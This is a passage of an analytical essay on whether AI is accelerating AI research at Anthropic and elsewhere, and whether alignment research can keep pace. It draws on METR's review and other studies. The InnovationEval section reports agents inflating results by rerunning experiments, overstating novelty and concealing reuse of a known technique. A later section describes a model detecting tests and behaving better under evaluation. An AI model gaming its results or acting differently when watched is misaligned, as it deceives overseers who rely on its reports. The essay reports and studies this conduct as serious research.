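METR's estimate also depended on how it analysed the benchmarks, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 is the better guide to Anthropic's own progress. At 1.4, a year would bring less than five months of extra progress, compared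 with about eleven months at 1.9.

The benchmarks are another weakness. Software or a language model can grade most of the tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex real-world work. The best models also already get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so further progress hardly shows up in the scores.

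METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the extra speed. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

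Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's published reasoning therefore gives only part of the basis for its conclusions. Its staff also disagreed among themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

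Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have helped show whether alignment teams were getting more compute as the rest of the company sped up.

Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not doubled its pace. METR also read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

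The difference matters because Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at roughly a doubling of progress caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out in November, more than three months later. If the pace had doubled, that delay would equal more than six months of progress at the earlier rate.

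### Did Anthropic just catch up?

The acceleration at Anthropic resembles an earlier one at OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. If AI coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the best scores overall should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. So perhaps each company sped up only once, when it began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did a year after OpenAI.

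This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. If other companies had already sped up by October 2025, adding their models to the comparison would raise the earlier rate and shrink the apparent acceleration. The explanation also fits METR's view that other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

A similar effect shows up in the companies' revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI was growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a bigger part of it, without either company having to speed up. Progress at the frontier of AI capabilities can accelerate in the same way when a faster company takes the lead.

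METR reviewed evidence from inside Anthropic and concluded that AI explains most of the speed-up that persists now, whatever started it, but Anthropic redacted that evidence. The next year of scores should help separate the two explanations. A late start with reasoning models would have raised Anthropic's rate of progress once, after which it should stay about constant. If AI is speeding up research and each better model speeds it up more, the rate should keep rising.

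### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence, tries to estimate this speedup, called the labour uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the term precisely. An uplift of 4 means that a company would find its AI tools just as useful as having no AI help but staff who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

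Her calculation starts from effective compute. Since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, better algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration. If algorithms and training compute each supplied half of earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace:

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If algorithms accounted for two-thirds of earlier progress, a factor of 2.5 would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

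How much faster researchers must work to speed up algorithmic progress depends on how their labour combines with research compute. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function that weights the two equally, so if research compute keeps growing as before, progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast to improve algorithms two to three times as fast.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When algorithms improve faster, researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, while Anthropic keeps hiring at about its old rate. The uplift therefore has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, Anthropic needs an uplift of about 10. Its staff informally report about 12 with the company's internal models.

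The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because squaring magnifies any error in the first step. If the true overall speed-up is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a labour uplift of only 2.6, before any allowance for harder ideas. If the speed-up is 3, the high end, the uplift is 25. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially more or less than 10.

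Other estimates were much lower until recently. When Anthropic first reported that Mythos gave its staff a fourfold uplift, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought an uplift that large was very unlikely. Kokotajlo's mid-2026 estimate of the coding uplift was twofold, and on his assumptions it would have grown to about threefold by November. Coding is the part of research where AI helps most, so a tenfold uplift across a researcher's whole job is hard to reconcile with a threefold uplift for coding alone.

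Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a way to reconcile the figures. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses to train models, but this leaves the compute it uses for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas on. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

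software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive, and the company also gives them three times as much research compute as it otherwise would have. Progress is then three times as fast. Labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%, because their exponents are 0.55 and 0.45. If METR is right that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, faster researchers account for 44% of the total (55% of 80%), extra research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

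This changes Cotra's result a great deal. The table shows the labour uplift needed for various overall speed-ups, with and without extra research compute. It assumes that algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, that labour and research compute have equal weight, and that AI caused the whole speed-up. It leaves out Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which would raise every figure in the last two columns.

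| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift if research compute keeps its old growth | Labour uplift if research compute rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 5 | 25 | 5 |

A threefold uplift is much easier to believe than a ninefold one, and it is close to Kokotajlo's figure for coding. So the doubling METR found does not require researchers to be ten times as fast, if Anthropic also gave them about three times as much research compute as it would have without AI.

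Whether Anthropic did this is not public. Tadepalli infers it from what a well-run company would want to do, but compute is expensive, and chips for experiments have to come from training runs, serving customers or new purchases. If research compute rose only by the square root of the labour uplift, labour's part in METR's 80% would rise from 44% to 57%. Spending data don't settle the question. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But fourfold annual growth was already part of the old pace, so only an increase above that trend could explain an acceleration.

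METR and Tadepalli are also asking slightly different questions. If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then AI caused the whole change, and without AI the extra chips would have been much less useful. Tadepalli wants to know which input produced the speed-up, because he thinks regulators might limit one of them, and he concludes that his result favours limits on research compute. His answer also affects forecasts. A company can raise the share of its chips used for research only until it has no other uses left to cut, so some of the recent speed-up may not happen again.

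### How fast do researchers actually work with AI?

Direct measurements could show whether the labour uplift is closer to 3 or 10, but all of them have serious weaknesses. The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, which reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The daily amount per engineer had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

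Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert the eightfold increase in code into a research uplift. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, he found an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone in every economic model he tried. A simple Cobb-Douglas model illustrates the conversion. If code and all other inputs have equal weight, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of one third, output doubles.

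The weak point is the assumption about quality. If AI writes twice as many lines as an engineer would for the same job, useful output rises fourfold, and the two gains fall to 2 and 1.6. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

Other people's estimates of their gains from AI tend to be lower than those from Anthropic's staff. In METR's (2026) survey on the use of AI at work, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected this gap because AI can speed up a task without making it more worthwhile. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR saw reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents reported.

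Such answers are hard to interpret even inside one company. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as evidence that its model could not yet automate research. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also cited its own earlier research, which had shown that it is difficult to get accurate answers to such questions.

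Randomised trials avoid this problem by measuring what people do. METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, assigned experienced open-source developers to do tasks with or without AI. They took about 20% longer with AI. The tools have changed almost completely since then, so the result is now mostly of historical interest, and METR can't easily repeat the test.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, conclude that the data from METR's second trial are an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. The trial began in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but many people refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused probably gained the most from it, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed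 up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time they had spent on each task.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

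This compares two AI models, so it does not show how much either one helps over no AI. It also counts only human working time, not the time an agent spent running by itself. Making a script run faster is a task with an obvious score, which is where AI does best. Even so, a gain of 1.8 times from four months of model releases suggests the uplift on such tasks is growing quickly.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

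Epoch AI tested agents on a much less convenient kind of task, rediscovering an advance in machine learning that people have already made. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes early results from this test, InnovationEval. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results until they succeeded or gave up.

The human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, blocked its internet access, and asked it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

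Neither model came close to matching SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol improved slightly on the existing method, apparently by copying techniques it already had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method also made training much slower. Over similar running times, and counting only the improvements the rules allowed, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

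Both models nevertheless reported success. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Scores vary by chance, so even if a method has no effect, the best of ten runs will score about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. Both also described their methods as newer than they were. A person therefore has to check such work closely, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

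Newer models did better, but no model matched the original result, even with the paper in memory or in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement SDPO after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

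InnovationEval covers only one human discovery so far, and AI might do better on others. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models of a year ago would have. The InnovationEval result also doesn't contradict METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, where people choose the ideas and catch the mistakes. The two results suggest that AI speeds up research mainly by doing work that people direct. This kind of progress depends on how much people can direct and check, so it should be slower than in forecasts that start from full automation.

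### What other companies report

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

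AI writes most of the code at both companies, yet METR found that the pace of progress had doubled at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind found no change in its own. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how fast a company is progressing. The companies may use AI differently, or Anthropic may have caught up on reasoning models, a gain Google had already made. Each company also measures progress with its own index, and only Anthropic's has had an outside review of this kind.

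Google DeepMind's position may be changing. In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors rather than full automation. His remark came less than two months after the company's earlier statement. AI's effect may have grown in that time, but the company published no new figures with the remark, which is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

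OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026, it reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to AI coding work. This shows that its researchers rely on agents far more than they did, but not how much faster its models improve as a result. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code has the same limitation.

The estimates for Anthropic have risen over time. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic estimated 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in later documentation for a smaller model. METR then estimated 1.9. These figures come from largely the same index with new models added, so they don't independently confirm one another, but they do show that each new model scored high enough to raise the estimated trend.

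### Do new models arrive more often?

New models arrive more often than in 2025, but how much more often depends on whether smaller updates count. After Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, or one model every three months. Over the following year, its best model changed five times, or once every 2.3 months (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2). Without the three smaller updates (Opus 4.1, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2), the interval fell from six months to about four.

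Google has moved even faster. In November 2026 it released Gemini 4 Neon, Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

More frequent releases do not by themselves show faster progress, because the pace also depends on how much each release improves. Anthropic's index earlier rose by about 15 points a year. The company could have made that gain in two releases of 7.5 points or five releases of 3 points, and progress would have been equally fast. Competition for customers gives companies a reason to prefer small, frequent releases.

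Several releases can also come from one training run. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models in METR's chart share a date with public models, and took each pair to be versions of the same pretrained model. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or roughly three weeks of progress at the current rate of about 29 points a year. Counting every such version as a generation would make the development cycle look much shorter than it is.

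Release dates can also mislead in the other direction, since a company may use a model internally for months and never sell it. METR avoided both problems by measuring the slope of the scores, which doesn't depend on the number of models.

For alignment researchers, the size of the step from one model to the next matters more than the pace of progress or the number of releases. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the 2.3 months between releases now bring 4.6 months of progress at the old rate, up from 3 months in 2025. Excluding smaller updates, the steps would have grown from 6 months of progress to about 8. Each new model would then be a third to a half further from the last than it used to be, because release intervals have shortened by less than progress has sped up. With METR's lower figure of a 1.4-fold speedup, the steps would be about the same size as before. The calculation covers only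 a handful of releases, so one late model would change it noticeably.

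## Why might safety research speed up less than capability research, or more?

Larger steps between models would matter less if alignment researchers could study each model faster. How much faster they can go depends on how they spend their time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one alignment iteration takes 60 days: 30 days of coding and analysis, 20 days of waiting for computers to run the experiments, and 10 days of human judgement about what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the iteration takes

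30 ÷ 10 + 20 + 10 = 33 days

That is a speed-up of 1.8. If better-designed experiments also halve the computing time, the iteration takes 23 days, a speed-up of 2.6. Even if coding and computing took no time, people would still need 10 days for their judgements, so the speed-up can't exceed six.

Capability research involves the same kinds of work in different proportions. Suppose a capability iteration also takes 60 days, but researchers can settle most questions with benchmark scores, so it needs 28 days of computing and only 2 of judgement.

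| | Alignment iteration | Capability iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 days | 60 days |
| Coding and analysis ten times as fast | 33 days | 33 days |
| Computing time also halved | 23 days | 19 days |
| Coding and computing take no time | 10 days | 2 days |

Both iterations speed up equally at first because coding takes up the same share of each. The capability iteration pulls ahead only once judgement makes up much of the remaining time, and it could eventually go 30 times as fast. So while AI mostly helps with coding, the two kinds of research may seem to keep pace, even if alignment later falls far behind. A 23-day iteration is also almost twice as long as the 12-day generations a company would need to keep its steps small at ten times today's speed.

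In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher describes a project in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The team trained very small networks with many combinations of settings, looked at the results, and changed the settings or the training method. The researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tools, with no smarter models, could make this work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier, because AI agents could run several rounds by themselves. Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy networks to real models, so runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. This is one person's guess about one project, but other alignment researchers will also have to move from toy networks to real models,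 and their speed-ups may shrink in the same way.

### Research that is hard to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that research is easier to automate when people can evaluate the results. If they can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI on their verdicts, or try one approach after another and keep what works. If they can't, the AI may learn to appeal to evaluators' biases or cheat on the test, or people may not know what to make of its output.

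Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check the results. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether some quantity improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", which includes most of biology and physics, they ask whether the experiment was sound, whether the explanation fits the data, and whether its predictions come true. He puts mathematics here too, because mathematicians have reliable ways to check a proof. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue. An idea's originality doesn't determine its category. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it belongs to normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

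Much capability research is number-go-up, and some of it is normal science. Alignment research is more mixed. Measuring how often a model blackmails people gives a number. Working out why it does so is normal science, and Carlsmith thinks AI could automate such work about as easily as physics or biology. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can rerun a model as often as they like, look inside it and get results at computer speed. But deciding which future dangers to prepare for, or whether a set of experiments adds up to a convincing argument that a model is safe, is largely conceptual. Carlsmith worries most about this part because people have a poor record of settling such questions.

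Carlsmith still thinks that automating the experimental work first could help with the rest. Researchers could use the automated experiments to test ways of evaluating work that they can't judge directly. For example, they could leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory could reach the right answers with the AI's help. If a method works where the answers are known, researchers have more reason to trust it where they aren't. But Carlsmith admits that such tests are harder to run in philosophy and forecasting, the fields closest to conceptual alignment research, so researchers would have less evidence that the methods work for conceptual alignment research, where they most need them.

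Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will speed up capabilities much more than alignment. Capability researchers have scores to optimise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best models went from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers want models that don't deceive or seek power, but have few good ways to measure either. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues also suspect that safety will be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

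The SWE-bench scores show that AI improves quickly at things people can measure, but they don't show that capability research got faster. Lermen gives no measured speed-up for either kind of research. He also goes too far in saying that models can't fake high performance. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, agents inflated their results by repeating runs and keeping the best scores. Such cheating is fairly easy to expose, though, because someone else can rerun the method.

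Repeating an alignment test doesn't help if the model recognises it as a test. Lermen cites an Anthropic study in which researchers examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity during tests and found signs that it suspected a test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. When they suppressed that internal signal, the model misbehaved modestly more often. The tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was, but they were still informative. The problem could get worse, since another study Lermen cites found that larger models recognise tests more often.

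How far alignment research falls behind capability research depends on how much capability research also needs judgement that nobody can score. Two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) give preliminary evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research on their own. The paper also warns that AI might speed up AI research without this ability. If improving scores is enough to advance capabilities, capability research will accelerate while the pace of conceptual alignment work still depends on human researchers. If capabilities also depend on open-ended research, human researchers will limit the pace of both.

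### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI worry more that automated alignment research will be fast but wrong than that it will be slow. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that AI could produce a convincing but false case that a new model is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success, and hard to supervise if people also systematically misjudge the result. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a frontier model is hard to supervise, and alignment research involves many such decisions.

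Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes in these tasks to be harder to find than people's. An AI trained on reviewers' approval learns to avoid the errors they notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. AI also makes mistakes that few people would look for. For example, it might store a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that the researchers are testing for scheming. In time, AI may also rely on arguments that no person can follow.

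People already read only a tiny share of what AI agents write, and that share will shrink. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers writing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second would produce roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time readers could read. This assumes very fast agents that almost never wait for experiments.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that many correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies look for signs of scheming and that each has a 50% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

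0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models form their character, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is false, in which case none of them could detect anything. The chance that all ten miss the scheming is then at least 10%, a hundred times higher, even if nobody made a mistake.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their training and blind spots. The thousandth study by the same model may therefore add very little evidence, so a team that publishes ten times as much may not learn ten times as much. Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by having AI periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly.

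In most sciences, researchers discover their mistakes when later experiments fail. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and experiments eventually showed they were wrong. A dangerous AI may leave no chance to correct a mistake in safety research, whereas a similar mistake in capability research usually leads only to a failed training run, as Carlsmith notes.

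Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so their argument applies mainly to AI beyond human level. Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because his target is AI that does alignment research as well as the best people, and its work would be easier to check than a superintelligence's. He would judge both the AI researcher and its output, for example by studying how it behaves on similar but easier problems.

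In the 60-day example, a company could get past the sixfold limit by letting AI make the judgements as well. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right, nobody could tell whether the iteration's conclusions had become less reliable.

### Can faster thinking make up for serial time?

Some alignment researchers think the limit is serial time, the time needed for steps that must be done in order. In one toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of that, 900 person-years can be split into five-year pieces that 180 people could do at the same time. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces, and adding researchers doesn't speed these up, because each step within a piece builds on the understanding gained in the previous one. Even with a million researchers, the work would take at least 25 years.

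The numbers are invented, but some fields do seem to have developed this way. In parts of mathematics and physics, people first built up a subject around flawed concepts, and a later generation knew the subject well enough to replace those concepts. Research on how current models behave is much easier to divide, since many people can run tests at the same time. Developing theories of what makes a mind pursue one goal and not another is probably harder to divide.

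More copies of an AI researcher would not shorten the 25-year pieces of work, but faster AI researchers could. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, as in Forethought's scenario, could do 25 years of thinking in 10 months. Whether this is fast enough depends on how quickly capabilities advance. The table assumes that capabilities would reach a dangerous level in three years at today's pace.

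| Progress speed-up | Time left | Thinking speed needed to finish 25 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 8 times human speed |
| 2 | 18 months | 17 times |
| 3 | 12 months | 25 times |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 83 times |

An AI that thinks 30 times as fast would finish in time in the first three cases. But the work is unlikely to be all thinking. If a tenth of it consists of experiments that can't go faster, or of people absorbing new ideas at their own speed, the 25 years shrink only to

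2.5 + 22.5 ÷ 30 = 3.25 years

This is too long even at today's pace, so a small amount of slow work could cancel most of the benefit of fast thinking.

Experiments, like training runs, have steps that can't be done in parallel. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips make each one shorter. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, also doubts that huge numbers of identical researchers would add much, because they would share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects a large one-off gain in teamwork, because AI researchers can share code and notes instantly and need no training to join a project.

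Smarter AI could also shorten the chain by taking fewer wrong turns. And AI doesn't need to wait for an older generation of researchers to retire, though a new model trained on the same writings may inherit the same flawed concepts.

These limits also apply to capability research. Trammell wrote about AI research in general, and if serial steps slow capability research, alignment researchers gain time. Serial work makes safety research fall behind only if it takes up a larger share of safety research than of capability research. That seems likely for theory and doubtful for most experiments. The toy model assumes that a tenth of alignment work is serial, but nobody has measured the true share for either field.

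### Which kinds of research would AI automate first?

The post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) combines several of these arguments into a score. It covers which areas of AI research AI will first speed up tenfold, and illustrates why the order matters with an invented scenario. In 2030, AI makes capability research ten times as fast, but it doesn't do the same for alignment research until 2032. In those two years, capabilities would advance as much as they would in 20 years at the old pace.

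The model covers five areas of safety research and five of capability research, each scored from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means the factor makes a speed-up more likely. The author skimmed papers from each area and scored them, asked three AI models to do the same, and averaged the results, giving more weight to the human scores. The table shows the average for each group of five areas.

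| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
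| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Capability research scores 1.2 points higher than safety research overall, but the two most important factors, which are equally weighted, nearly cancel out. Clear feedback favours capabilities by about 4 points, and the need for compute favours safety by about 3.6. Most of the final gap comes from the other factors, above all the larger share of engineering in capability research. The result is fairly stable when the weights change. Leaving out scheming reduces the gap to 0.9 points. For safety to catch up, the weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4, with the other weights unchanged.

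The individual areas overlap more than the averages suggest.

| Area | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Making training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (getting safe work from AI that might be untrustworthy) | Safety | 5.78 |
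| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge AI's work) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Pretraining algorithms, which have driven much of the progress in capabilities, rank below three kinds of safety research because testing them takes so much compute. Alignment theory scores 10 out of 10 for not needing compute, but it ranks last because progress is very hard to verify.

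The scores are guesses, and the model took about a week to build. The model leaves out how well researchers can work in parallel and how much time they lose to human decisions, which also limit the 60-day iteration and the toy model of serial time. It predicts only the order in which areas of research speed up, so a gap of 1.2 points could mean that capability research reaches a tenfold speed-up a few months or several years before safety research.

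### Reasons to expect safety research to speed up more

The compute scores reflect the argument, which Carlsmith also makes, that AI labour could speed up alignment experiments more than capability experiments because they often need much less compute. Suppose that the alignment iteration in the 60-day example has 45 days of coding and analysis, 5 of computing and 10 of judgement. A tenfold uplift on the coding and analysis shortens it to 19.5 days, a speed-up of 3.1, while the compute-heavy capability iteration still takes 33 days, a speed-up of 1.8. In this case safety research gains more from the first wave of automation, although the 10 days of judgement would limit its speed-up to sixfold even if the other work took no time.

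The researcher David Demitri Africa, in notes on which alignment work AI might automate first, describes reducing compute use further by running, say, ten experiments on weak models instead of one on a large model. He also reports the view that machine learning is easier to automate than theoretical computer science, because trying many things can partly replace intuition in machine learning, while it is hard to check whether a theorist has simplified a problem in the right way.

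Experiments that need little compute may not always be enough. In Carlsmith's example, if ordinary pretraining produced scheming models, researchers would have to compare different ways of pretraining, which is some of the most compute-intensive research. Results from weak models may also fail to carry over to strong ones, and the interpretability project slowed down when it moved to real models.

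Safety research might also have more easy discoveries left, because fewer people have worked on it. As an invented example, suppose people have put 1,000 years of work into safety and 100,000 into capabilities, and AI adds 10,000 years to each. Cumulative effort becomes 11 times as large in safety and 1.1 times as large in capabilities. If returns to research are 1 in both fields, meaning that doubling cumulative effort doubles the quality of the methods, quality rises by the same factors.

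Safety has no measure like effective compute, so it is hard to say what "11 times as good" means there. The easy discoveries may also not be the ones that matter, if aligning a strong model requires a kind of theory that nobody has begun to develop. And AI has fewer examples to learn from in a young field. But the main point seems sound, because a field with little work behind it can multiply its total effort much faster than an established one.

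Capability research may also become harder to check. Testing whether a new training method makes an AI better at week-long tasks may take a week, while many alignment tests, such as checking whether a model resorts to blackmail in a made-up scenario, take minutes. Capability researchers avoid this problem in areas with a quick score, such as pretraining, where they can measure how well a model predicts text. Alignment research can also be slow to check, since an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power might pass short tests for years.

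Companies also have commercial reasons to solve some of the problems that hold back alignment. An AI that cheats on coding tests is a problem for capability researchers too, and customers want help with drug discovery and business strategy, where results are also hard to judge. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating such work, and some of their methods should carry over to alignment. The blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) suggests that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, including in how well they follow their developers' written rules. It adds that this improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes, and that models are still vulnerable to deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. The post presents these claims as intuitions and illustrates them with invented graphs.

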